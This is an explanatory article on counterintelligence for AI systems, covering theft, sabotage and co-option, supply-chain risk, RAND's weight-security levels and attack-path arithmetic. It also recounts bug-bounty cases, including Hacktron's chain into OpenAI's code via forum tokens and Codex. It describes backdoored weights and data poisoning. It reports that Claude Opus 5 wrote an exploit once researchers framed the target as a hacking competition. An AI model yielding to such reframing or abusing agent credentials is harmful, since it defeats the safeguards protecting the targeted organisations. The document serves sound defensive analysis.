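# Counterintelligence for AI systems: finding the weak points, guarding against infiltration and deciding how much to spend

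## What counterintelligence is, and what an AI system is made of

Counterintelligence is work to discover, block, mislead or exploit an adversary's spying, sabotage and recruitment. Governments developed it to protect their secrets, armies and spies. Organisations that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) now need it too, because a hostile state, a competitor or a criminal group may want to copy an AI system, break it or secretly repurpose it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered US security agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. Under the order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), these partnerships may include shared threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres.

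### How counterintelligence differs from security

Section 3003 of title 50, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023), defines counterintelligence as "information gathered, and activities conducted, to protect against" international terrorism, and against espionage, other intelligence activities, sabotage and assassinations carried out by or on behalf of a foreign government, organisation or person. All of these threats involve a human opponent, so the definition excludes floods and careless programmers, even though either can ruin an AI system. Read literally, it also excludes theft by one American company from another.

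The word "protect" makes counterintelligence sound like guard duty, but American officials have long tried to distinguish the two. Poteat (2017), in *Counterintelligence, Homeland Security, and Domestic Intelligence*, quotes the definition in Executive Order 12333 of 1981, which expressly excluded programmes for the security of personnel, buildings, documents and communications. The amended wording, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Defining Counterintelligence* (2018), adds more active verbs before "protect against": identify, deceive, exploit and disrupt. In November 2025 members of Congress proposed a similar change to the statute, in a bill that would add deter, disrupt, investigate and exploit (House Intelligence Committee, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025).

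In *Extending the Theoretical Structure of Intelligence to Counterintelligence*, Prunckun (2014) tried to work out how these activities fit together. He sorted the recurring themes in field manuals, textbooks, journal articles and government reports into four principles: deter, detect, deceive and neutralise. Locks, passwords and background checks belong mostly under deterrence. Deception means giving the opponent's decision makers a false picture. In 1944, for example, the Allies led German commanders to expect the invasion of Europe later than it came and somewhere other than Normandy. Neutralising means destroying or paralysing the opponent's operation, or making the opponent lose interest in it. Prunckun treats security as the foundation of deterrence, but concludes that counterintelligence is "not a security function per se" because analysis is at its core. In his theory, the defender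 can be any organisation and the opponent any person or group with hostile intent, so it also covers an AI laboratory facing a ransomware gang.

Suppose somebody uses an engineer's leaked password to open confidential files. A security team will cancel the password, find out how it leaked and close the gap to everyone, whether student, thief or foreign intelligence service. A counterintelligence officer investigating the same event asks who did it, what they wanted, which colleagues or suppliers they have already reached, and what they can be led to believe next. Prunckun divides the work of finding out who did it into five steps: notice the event, identify the person, identify the organisation behind the person, find out where the person is now, and gather facts that prove involvement. The defender may take that proof to court or use it instead to confuse or deceive the opponent.

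All of that depends on knowing the opponent. In *What Are We Talking About Now, When We Talk About Counterintelligence?*, Ehrman (2024) defines the field as the study of how foreign intelligence services are organised and behave, and the use of that knowledge. Ehrman, who worked in the CIA's Counterintelligence Center, gives the example of Ghost Stories, the American operation against Russian spies living in the United States under false identities. Analysts who had studied Russia for years helped plan the operation, which ran for more than a decade and ended in the arrest of the whole network. A team that measured success by how fast it removed intruders would probably have caught one or two early and missed the rest.

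Not all of this applies to private companies. A hospital or a software firm cannot arrest anyone, and Prunckun suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, that offensive measures help in national security but backfire in business. He also based his theory on writing about practice rather than on trials of what works, and eleven years later Moyers (2025) still complained that the field had no established theory.

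### Theft, sabotage and co-option

An adversary can have three aims against an AI system. Theft means taking the model, the know-how behind it or the data that passes through the system. Sabotage means stopping the system or making it useless. Co-option means making a person, supplier, model or piece of software serve the adversary while still appearing to serve the system's owner.

These aims match three properties that security specialists try to preserve and that the White House memorandum uses to define AI security. Confidentiality means outsiders cannot read or copy what they should not. Availability means the system works when its owner needs it. Integrity means nobody has altered the system without the owner's knowledge. For example, an imaginary hospital has a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines after they go home and books their follow-up appointments.

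| Aim | Property under attack | At the hospital | What the hospital notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Confidentiality | An intruder copies patients' conversations, or the model itself | Often nothing, since the original still works |
| Sabotage | Availability | The chatbot stops, or slows until patients give up | The failure, though not always its cause |
| Co-option | Integrity | The chatbot gives certain patients bad advice, or passes their details to an outsider, and serves everyone else well | Nothing, while the answers look normal |

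The match is rough. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes attackers who go beyond breaking into networks and target an AI system's output by slowing the system down, flooding it with false alarms or making it less accurate. A system flooded with false alarms is still running, so it appears available, but the attacker has sabotaged it by corrupting its integrity. Co-option can also be a means of theft, as in the table, but it is distinct because the owner goes on trusting the system.

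That trust is why a co-opted system can be worse than a stolen one. If thieves copy the chatbot, the harm depends on how they use the copy, and the hospital's own version still gives patients the right answers. A co-opted chatbot gives patients harmful advice in the hospital's name, and staff become less inclined to check it with every month of good service. Smith and Ingram reproduce a demonstration from 2017 in which an image-recognition model mistook a stop sign with a small yellow square on it for a speed-limit sign. The model read stop signs without the square correctly, so ordinary testing would have missed the fault.

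The human counterpart is the double agent, who pretends to work for one side while serving the other. Ehrman believed for thirty years that such operations were not worth the trouble, and said so in print in 2009. He changed his mind after studying more cases, many with the CIA as the victim, and now believes a well-run double agent can devastate the service that trusts him. This is one practitioner's judgement, and theft can still do more harm in some cases. A hospital can replace a co-opted chatbot once somebody finds out, but an owner cannot recall a model that strangers have copied, as Meta found in 2023 when LLaMA leaked onto public websites.

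### From data to weights

The hospital bought its chatbot service from a small health-software company (the vendor), which built it from a model that a large AI laboratory had trained and released for anyone to download. The model is one of many components, and the easiest way into the system is usually outside the model.

The laboratory began by gathering text from the web, including medical journals and patient forums, partly through an outside organisation that copies web pages in bulk. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that any such source can change its content or format without notice, and that the change enters the dataset unnoticed unless somebody recorded the state of the source at the time. (A supply chain here means all the outside sources of data, software, models, hardware and services that go into a system.) People then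 label some of the data, for example by marking which of two answers is better. The vendor hired a labelling company for this, and the company's freelancers graded several thousand replies to patients' questions. The hospital therefore already depends on the owners of a great many websites, on whoever copied the pages, and on freelancers whose names it will never learn.

Training turns the data into a model. A program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and slightly adjusts a very large set of numbers to improve the next prediction. It repeats this millions of times. The first long run, pretraining, starts from scratch and costs so much that few organisations attempt it. Fine-tuning continues the process with a smaller, specialised dataset, such as the vendor's graded replies.

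Most of the code that does all this comes from strangers. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects, each with documented use in real products, that together cover an AI system from data collection to daily operation. Those projects list 4,664 software packages that they need directly. Including the packages that those need in turn, the total is 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. For every line that an operator chose, nearly four more came with it. The vendor would use only part of such a set, so its total would be smaller, but it would still run code by thousands of authors it never picked.

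Training needs racks of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). One company designs the chip and another manufactures it. Others assemble the servers, write the firmware (the low-level software built into a device) and supply power and cooling. The vendor rents its chips from a cloud company, whose technicians have physical access to the machines but work for neither the vendor nor the hospital. The system also depends on the driver, the software that lets programs use the chip. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, one driver update can change both the results of training and the answers of a finished model.

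Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model. The vendor downloaded its copy from a public hub for models, so the hospital also trusts the hub, along with the laboratory and everyone there who could alter a training run.

An engineer can check an ordinary program by reading it, or by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the two versions. Neither check works for a model's weights, because nobody can tell from reading them what the model will do, and repeating the same training procedure on the same machines produces different weights. A digital fingerprint of the weights file can show that nobody swapped it in transit, but not how it was made. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that an attacker who controls the laboratory's training machines can plant a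 backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) and the model will still have valid provenance records. Repeating the training on clean machines would not expose the backdoor, because the weights would differ anyway.

### From weights to the ward

Inference is the use of a finished model. A patient types a question, and the model passes it through the weights and produces a reply piece by piece. The weights stay fixed while this happens, but much around them can change. The vendor's software adds written instructions to the question, along with relevant passages it looks up in the hospital's leaflets (a step called retrieval). It then sends the reply through guardrails, which are filters that block or rewrite unsuitable answers. Another supplier provides the guardrails, and yet another firm stores the logs, which include patients' questions.

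Somebody could edit a leaflet tonight and change tomorrow's advice without touching the model, and the hospital might not find out for some time. Ordinary software tends to crash when a part goes wrong, but an AI system, as Cesarano and Monperrus describe it, keeps returning plausible answers while the dashboards show normal speed and few errors. This makes both honest mistakes and deliberate tampering hard to notice.

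The chatbot is an agent, an AI system that takes actions with tools and accounts, because it can book appointments. The model writes a structured request, a small adapter program turns it into a command to another system, and the result comes back to the model for the next step. The chatbot uses this process to reach the patient-records system, the appointment calendar and a text-message service, each made by a different company. A co-opted chatbot could mislead a patient even without these tools, but with them it can also open the patient's file and send it somewhere.

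People have access at every stage, from the laboratory's researchers to the vendor's engineers and the contractors who look after the hospital's own network. Some suppliers are not on anyone's list. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by Plexal, a British firm, and GCSCC, an Oxford University centre, uses the term "grey zones" for places where control and responsibility are unclear. These include outsourced labelling, downloaded models, add-ons for agents and unofficial use, such as when a nurse pastes notes into a public chatbot and so adds another company without telling anybody.

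The hospital has signed contracts with perhaps four of these parties: the vendor and the companies behind its records, calendar and text messages. Seeing so little of the supply chain seems to be common. In the Plexal and GCSCC study, 78% of workshop participants had limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain, but the survey had just 18 respondents from 13 organisations, so the figure is only a hint. Far richer institutions are in a similar position. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that America's security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own, with computing from the cloud companies and models from the laboratories.

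The hospital cannot watch all of these people, and trying to would be a mistake. Ehrman predicted that the US counterintelligence strategy of 2020–22 would fail because it kept adding things to protect without ranking them or the threats.

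## Choosing what to protect and against whom

Before buying any protection, a defender therefore needs to list what an adversary could steal, break or take over, rank the items by the harm each loss would do, and decide which adversary each item must be protected against. The cost depends largely on the adversary. A lock that stops a passing thief costs a few pounds, while stopping a foreign intelligence service may require a new building.

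For the hospital's chatbot, the patients' conversations and the soundness of the advice matter far more than the model. Anyone can download the original model, and copying the vendor's fine-tuned version would save a thief little more than the cost of grading a few thousand replies. A laboratory that sells access to a model but keeps the weights to itself would put the weights near the top of its list, because a thief could run the copy with its safeguards removed.

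### Five attackers and five levels

The common scale for classifying attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND of what it would take to prevent the theft of a leading model's weights. The researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They sorted attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation.

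| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with far less money but real access |
| 4 | State service, standard operation | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and state powers such as intercepting communications |
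| 5 | State service, top priority | About 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, and techniques years ahead of public knowledge |

Insiders and crime syndicates are in the same row because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures needed only partly overlap. The most capable states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones.

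Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed against the attacker in the same row. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attacker (at SL2 and SL4, most of that attacker's operations), but is more cautious about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. In 2024 the researchers thought nobody could yet reach SL5. The later SL5 Standard is meant to fill that gap.

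*Securing AI Model Weights* bases the contents of each security level on a list of 38 attack vectors, individual techniques such as bribing an employee or exploiting out-of-date software. The vectors fall into nine categories, and only one category, with five vectors, is specific to AI. The other 33 would work against almost any technology company.

The experts then estimated, for each vector and each attacker, the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with level 1 security. Success meant getting closer to the weights, even if reaching them would take further steps. The estimates also allowed for whether the attacker would think the attempt worth the cost and risk. RAND scored the chances from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), with each score covering 20 percentage points. For instance, finding an existing flaw in the machine-learning software scored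 1 for an amateur and 5 for the most capable state.

A countermeasure is generally first included at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. Training an agent to get hired by the target scored 1 for every attacker up to a crime syndicate but 3 for a standard state operation, so a company worried only about criminals can set that threat aside. In RAND's table, nine vectors (eight in its text) are out of reach for criminals but feasible for states. They include armed break-ins and reading data from the signals that equipment gives off.

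A score of 1 describes a single attempt, so it does not mean safety. If ten amateurs each have a 10% chance of succeeding and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%.

The measures for protecting weights take advantage of the file's size. At SL2 the company keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops. At SL3 it gives fewer people access and makes them work through software that hinders copying. At SL4 the hardware limits how fast data can leave, and at SL5 the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except where customers are using the model. If the hardware let out one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to leave, which would give the defenders time to notice. At the same rate, a page describing how the company trained the model would leave in a few thousandths of a second.

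### Why training methods are harder to guard

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a second RAND study, extended the scale to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. These are valuable because better methods reduce the hardware needed. For language models between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, so a year of progress in methods was equivalent to having almost three times as many chips.

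The evidence again comes from expert opinion. Twenty people took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and the researchers interviewed eight experts individually. Participants judged whether each attack was feasible for each attacker and whether defences could reduce it. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores, compared the strength of the attackers and the defences, and adjusted the levels where one exceeded the other. The group was strong on security engineering, hardware and human spying but listed only one expert in AI research, so it was better placed to judge how secrets leak than how the remedies would affect a research team's work.

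Model weights are files, and a company can gather its copies in one place. It cannot do the same with a training recipe, which exists as code, as an internal document and as knowledge in the heads of the people who devised it. Each form can be stolen in a different way, and engineers have to see at least part of the recipe to use it. A valuable idea can also be short. Workshop participants thought that something as important as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through a chat at a party.

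The list of attacks grew to 44, in the same nine categories. Six are specific to insights:

- drawing information out of an employee in a seemingly innocent conversation;
- exploiting what former employees know;
- watching or listening from outside the building;
- planting cameras or microphones inside it;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

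The least technical of these can work very well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite 2016 experiments at 46 companies in which testers posing as snoops tried to capture sensitive information just by looking. The testers succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes.

Experts rated several attacks feasible for every attacker, even an amateur with $1,000. These included attacks through exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, as well as tricking staff and compromising outside software. They require little skill because they succeed mainly when the defender's people and procedures fail. Participants ranked human spying as the most serious category, and they worried as much about employees being careless at conferences as about employees taking bribes.

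The two studies disagree about attacks through outside software. In 2024 the experts gave an amateur at most a 20% chance of compromising code that a company builds into its own, while the later group rated such attacks highly at every level. This may be partly because insights are stored on many more machines than weights are. The scoring methods also differed, so the change is weak evidence that amateurs have become more capable.

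### Splitting up the secrets

A company cannot put all its know-how in one vault, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and separating the people, machines and files that hold each group. A thief who gets into one group then learns only some of the secrets. In their example, an imaginary company's training team has a recipe that saves a lot of computing, and a researcher on the data team needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data. With no protection, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to a laptop.

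At level 1 the company has proper login checks, encrypted messages and software that watches computers for intruders. Every employee, including the researcher, can still read the full recipe in the training team's files, so a thief needs to steal only one password.

At level 2, teams share sensitive work only with people who need it. The researcher's request goes through a manager to the training team's leader, who sends a summary of how the results vary with the data but not the full recipe. The company also encrypts its laptops, trains staff to expect spies and closes accounts promptly when people leave. Most of these measures are cheap and ordinary good practice.

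Level 3 formalises the habit. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone cleared for the training compartment writes the summary, and software records the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between those two teams. If an insider tries to collect secrets from several compartments, the attempt shows up in these records. The company also introduces restrictions that employees will notice. It ends research on personal devices and routine use of USB sticks, and begins watching for unusual behaviour by its own staff.

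At level 4 each compartment has separate encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every server in the data team's compartment still cannot read the training team's files. Two people must approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark identifying its recipient. Employees follow rules on foreign travel, report certain relationships and take compulsory holidays, during which a colleague may discover anything they have been hiding. The company stops using AI coding assistants that run on anyone else's machines and shields rooms against radio signals.

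By level 5 the teams work in separate, sealed buildings, and nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The researcher does not know who works on the recipe. Two security staff together carry the summary between buildings on a storage device. Nobody works on insights from home, and some staff may live on site. A hostile state has to recruit from or break into each compartment separately, so its costs rise with the number of compartments.

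This is a thought experiment, and it leaves out discoveries the data team might have made by reading the recipe. Workshop participants largely agreed that the higher levels are costly and that strong protection requires them. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justify the disruption. They also split by profession over physical measures. Former intelligence officers mostly considered shielded rooms essential, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted their value.

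### Weights at level 4, insights at level 2

An organisation can sensibly protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights.

The case is stronger because stolen weights work at once for anyone with the computers to run them, while stolen insights are useful only to someone who also has the chips, data and engineers to train a model. Insights also lose value as others discover the same methods or better ones. Level 4 security for weights mainly affects the servers that hold them and the limited number of people who handle them, whereas level 4 for insights changes how every researcher talks, travels and writes.

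A serious counterargument is that an important method may be worth more than any single model's weights, because a thief can use it to improve every later model. For a well-equipped rival state, which already has the chips and engineers, the method could be more useful than the weights. The 4-and-2 split therefore suits a company whose current model is dangerous or commercially valuable and whose methods are mostly known elsewhere, but it is a poor fit for a company with one great unpublished discovery.

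Protecting insights at level 4 and weights at level 2 makes much less sense than the reverse. Each insight level adds to the corresponding weight level, so a company cannot properly reach level 4 for insights without most of the protection that weights need at that level. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them.

### What the levels leave open

Every score in both studies is a judgement. The 2024 figures are rounded averages of opinions, some of which experts gave only in words, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. They broadly agreed about amateurs and criminals but not about states. Some told RAND that SL3 would be enough against everybody, while others said no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Real cases cannot settle the disagreement, because states rarely reveal their successes and victims often take years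 to discover them. RAND suspected its scores were too low for that reason.

The scores also go out of date, and RAND marked social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and all five AI-specific vectors as likely to change very quickly. RAND defines attackers by their people, time and money, and an amateur with AI agents that do skilled work cheaply may no longer belong in the first row.

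More importantly, neither study recommends which level a company should reach. The levels describe what a company would probably need to protect a given asset from a given attacker. The company still has to decide how valuable the asset is and how much disruption it justifies.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models could significantly help groups such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing create chemical or biological weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. It recommends about the same security for models that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers. Anthropic does not promise to meet the recommendation on its own, arguing that if careful companies slow down, the least careful will set the pace.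 *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. If that estimate is right, these companies are one level below Anthropic's recommendation.

### Five assets and three adversaries

An imaginary lab with 200 employees trains a model for medicine and drug discovery, keeps the weights private and sells access to hospitals and drug companies. Its weights are protected at level 2 and everything else at about level 1. The managers list five assets, starting with the one whose loss would do the most harm, and choose three adversaries: a professional opportunist (level 2), an insider recruited by a competitor (level 3) and a foreign intelligence service running a standard operation (level 4). They leave out top-priority state operations, which they could not stop and do not expect to attract.

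| Asset | Opportunist | Recruited insider | Foreign service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the training pipeline | No action: nothing to sell | **Spend:** one engineer can alter data or code unseen | Accept for now: easier ways to harm hospitals exist |
| Weights | No action: level 2 is enough | **Spend:** 60 people can copy the files | **Spend:** begin the slowest measures |
| Customer data | **Spend:** easy to sell or use for extortion | **Spend:** support staff can export records | **Spend:** delete old records |
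| Training methods | No extra spending once accounts are secure | Share only with those who need to know | Accept |
| Unreleased plans | No extra spending once accounts are secure | Accept: out of date within months | Accept |

The training pipeline comes first because an altered model could harm patients before anyone noticed. The weights come second because the lab could never recall a stolen copy. The training methods rank fourth because the lab adapted most of them from published work and expects rivals to catch up within a year. A lab with a secret breakthrough would rank its training methods first.

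Six of the 15 cells call for spending, and not all of them are on the right, where the attackers are strongest, because motive matters as well as ability. An opportunist has no use for the lab's training code but can quickly sell patients' records. The foreign service might also want those records, perhaps to learn about a politician's illness. The cheapest defence is for the lab to keep fewer of them.

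The most urgent work is in the insider column. RAND's experts gave a level 3 attacker a 60–80% chance of making progress through bribery against an average company with level 1 security, and the same chance through extortion. The lab can deal with two cells at once by removing most people's access to the weights and requiring a second engineer to approve every change to the training data or code. These measures would also hinder the foreign intelligence service, which might try to bribe the same engineers.

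The managers can use RAND's categories of attackers for the pipeline, but not its lists of measures, because both studies concern theft. The 2024 study explicitly excludes poisoned training data and the protection of a model's integrity. A lab could therefore reach SL4 for its weights and still train its next model on data that somebody had tampered with.

The foreign service's cell in the weights row is the hardest to fill in. Full level 4 protection might cost more than the lab earns, so for now the managers pay only for what takes years to arrange, such as a suitable building and a way of vetting staff. If tests showed that the next model could help a skilled team build a new biological weapon, theft would endanger far more people than just the lab's customers and owners. Under Anthropic's standard, the lab would then need the rest of level 4, whatever its revenue.

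## Finding the easiest way in

The managers of the imaginary lab have decided what to protect and from whom, but they haven't worked out how an adversary would get to it. An attack path is a sequence of steps that leads from something an outsider can reach, such as a public web page or an employee's inbox, to something worth protecting. Most assets have many attack paths, and an adversary needs only one of them.

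### Working backwards from the asset

It is easier to trace the paths backwards from the target, because outsiders can try an almost endless number of things, while only a limited number of accounts, machines and people can reach a particular file. To map the paths to its model weights, the lab lists everything that can read the files today. The list might include the accounts of 60 employees, the program that runs the model for customers, a backup service and the cloud company's administrators.

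The lab then asks the same question about each of those. Engineers can get into their own accounts, but so can whoever controls the sign-on system that checks their passwords, the help desk that resets them, their laptops, or any app with permission to act for them. Each branch ends at something an outsider can reach, such as a job advertisement or a free software package that the lab's code downloads automatically, as in the attacks through LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models.

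Apps are easy to forget because many never ask for a password again. An app holds a token, a string of characters showing that somebody has already signed in or given permission, and a thief who copies the token can often use it too. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*, attackers got in mainly through tokens in the 2025 Salesloft incident, which compromised more than 700 organisations.

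Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, advises companies to start with the credential (the password, key or token) rather than the AI agent that uses it (quoted in Plumb, 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*). The security team lists what the credential can read and change, which secrets it opens and which other systems it reaches. Avakian wants the list to show the permissions that actually exist, not the ones people assume, because an agent may have inherited everything its owner can do.

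AI models can do much of this searching. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, says the company now has its models look continuously for attack paths, including accounts with more access than they need and unintended trust between systems. Brockman also asked a publicly available model to check a simple personal website. In about 15 minutes, the model found 13 problems, many of them probably harmless alone but possibly serious in combination. OpenAI sells the model, so the story is partly an advertisement. Still, an adversary can run the same kind of search on the lab, so the lab should run it first.

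### Multiplying the steps

Next, the managers estimate each step: the chance that a particular adversary succeeds at it, given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. A path works only if every step works, so its chance of success is the product of the steps:

Chance that one path works = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An adversary who tries several independent paths fails only if all of them fail. If P₁ is the chance that the first path works, P₂ the second, and so on:

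Chance that at least one path works = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₘ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two routes lead to the lab's weights. The guarded route goes straight to the servers and has four barriers: the private network, a second login check, the access controls on the files, and a limit on how much data can leave. An intruder has a 10% chance of passing each barrier, so this route works one time in 10,000.

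The side route starts at an outside service that records the lab's meetings. The intruder has a 50% chance of taking over the lab's account there, then a 30% chance of finding a password or token that opens an engineer's account, and then a 60% chance of being able to use that account to copy the weights unnoticed. Multiplying these gives the side route a 9% chance of working, 900 times that of the guarded one.

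| Repair | Guarded route | Side route | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010% | 9.0% | 9.009% |
| Halve the chance at one guarded barrier | 0.005% | 9.0% | 9.005% |
| Halve the chance at one side step | 0.010% | 4.5% | 4.510% |

Halving the risk at any one of the three steps on the side route nearly halves the total risk, while doing the same at a guarded barrier barely changes it. The managers can therefore choose the step that is cheapest to improve, perhaps by keeping passwords out of recorded meetings or removing access to the weights from engineers who do not need it.

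The estimates don't need to be precise. Even if the side route were ten times harder than the managers thought, it would still be 90 times as likely to work as the guarded one. Leaving a route off the map is a worse mistake, because its risk then enters the formula as zero. The managers also have to repeat the calculation after every repair, since an adversary who finds one route closed will look for the next easiest.

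The easiest way in usually bypasses the model, because fooling a model gives an intruder only what it can say or do with its tools. An employee's account may open email, documents, code and several other systems. A lab also tends to guard its model carefully, while its sales team may take only an afternoon to choose a scheduling tool. Most of the attacks on RAND's list are not specific to AI.

### When barriers fail together

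People often estimate the chance of passing each barrier separately, when they should estimate it given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. This is a serious error when barriers share a weakness. Suppose all four barriers on the guarded route rely on the same sign-on system, and an intruder has a 2% chance of taking it over. Whoever controls that system can pose as an administrator and pass all four. The chance that the guarded route works rises about 200-fold, from 0.01% to just over 2%. An engineer who tested any one barrier would see little wrong, because the chance of passing it rises only from 10% to about 12%.

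A shared cause has the opposite effect when it links separate paths. If three side routes all begin with the same stolen password, they tend to succeed or fail together, so the formula for independent paths overstates the total risk. Protecting the password is also the best fix, because halving the chance that somebody steals it halves the total risk from all three routes, whereas improving a later step on one route leaves the other two unchanged.

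Brockman says OpenAI is designing its systems so that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once. To count independent controls, a defender has to check what each one relies on. For example, two login checks that use the same sign-on system are closer to one control than to two.

### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

In July 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, got from OpenAI's public help forum to its main code repository in less than 72 hours. They reported this through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find flaws. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) gives the researchers' account, and a Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Indian news outlet Mint, adds OpenAI's account.

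The forum ran on Discourse, software that another company makes and hosts, and people could log in with their OpenAI accounts. Hacktron suspected that anyone who controlled the forum could use this connection to get into other OpenAI services. On July 23 its researchers began examining how Discourse handled uploaded images. Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, found a flaw in a third-party image-processing component that Discourse used. The component's developers had fixed the flaw the year before without labelling the change as a security fix, which may be why Discourse was still using a version that had it.

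Opus 4.8 could not turn the flaw into a reliable attack. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of July 24. The new model refused to write an attack on a remote system until the researchers made their own rented copy of the forum look like part of a hacking competition. By the morning of July 25 it had broken into the copy, and later that day the researchers used the attack on OpenAI's forum.

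The forum's server gave the researchers access to members' sign-in tokens. These should have worked only on the forum, but they also worked on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of the tokens belonged to OpenAI employees, whose accounts the researchers could take over without the employees clicking on anything.

One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's private code, which was stored on GitHub. To show how far they had got, the researchers told that employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to a documentation file in the main repository. They then stopped, and OpenAI did not accept the change.

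All this took an agent a few days and people a few hours. Hacktron spent less than $3,000 to run AI models, but that covered a two-month project aimed at several companies, so the part aimed at OpenAI presumably cost less. OpenAI paid a $6,500 bounty. It later said the money was for the flaw on its own side, because the programme's rules excluded testing the forum.

OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report. It reduced what the forum's tokens could do and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions. Discourse says it repaired the image flaw the same day, while Hacktron says the repair was in place by the following Monday. Either repair would have blocked this attack, but restricting the tokens protects against more. It stops an intruder from using the forum to reach employees' accounts, whatever flaw somebody finds in the forum next, while the image repair closes only one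 way in. Hacktron says that breaking into any other service with the same sign-on would have given the same access, so a defender in OpenAI's position would need to check the tokens of every such service.

The path was long, but it relied on only two flaws, one in the image component and one in how much the tokens could access. After that, the researchers used connections that somebody had set up on purpose, from the employee's ChatGPT account to Codex and from Codex to GitHub. In the arithmetic, such steps have a chance of success close to 1, so adding them to a path barely makes it safer.

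Hacktron says it avoided reading any internal code, but OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and of descriptive data about private repositories. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the repository contains the company's algorithmic secrets, but they do not think it contains the weights. There is no evidence that the researchers reached the weights. Because they chose to stop, nobody learned whether a hostile intruder could have gone from the code to them.

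In an earlier breach, OpenAI's know-how was easier to reach than its models. In early 2023 or earlier, a hacker took details of its AI designs from an internal forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems that stored the GPT code and user data, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI.

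### Everything in one repository

The repository that Hacktron reached is a monorepo, a single store for the code of many projects. Engineers like monorepos because they can change several projects together, and a coding agent works better when it can see how the projects fit together. An intruder who takes over the agent can see the same code, and can use the agent to find the important parts much faster than a person could.

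GitHub's permissions do little to limit this. Plumb explains that a company can restrict an app to certain repositories, but cannot use them to hide one folder of a repository from an app that can read the rest. GitHub's other controls concern changes. A company can require a colleague to review each change before it enters the main code. Such review protects against sabotage and co-option but not against theft, because a thief only needs to read the code.

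If every engineer can read the whole monorepo, any training methods in it have roughly level 1 protection on RAND's scale for insights. Reaching level 2 would probably mean moving the sensitive methods into separate repositories. Avakian likewise warns against keeping code in one repository when different parts need different levels of trust. But after the split, engineers and their agents could no longer see some code that might have helped them. A less disruptive first step is to give each agent its own account, with narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, instead of letting it use its owner's account.

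### Anthropic's business software

In early October 2026 another security company, Cathedral Systems, reported that it had entered some of Anthropic's internal systems while testing them under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, which works on cyber operations for the American government and military. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* relays Anthropic's statement that the researchers spent several days looking for a way in through Anthropic's own software before they turned to business tools from other companies. AI agents found a way in through those tools within 12 hours.

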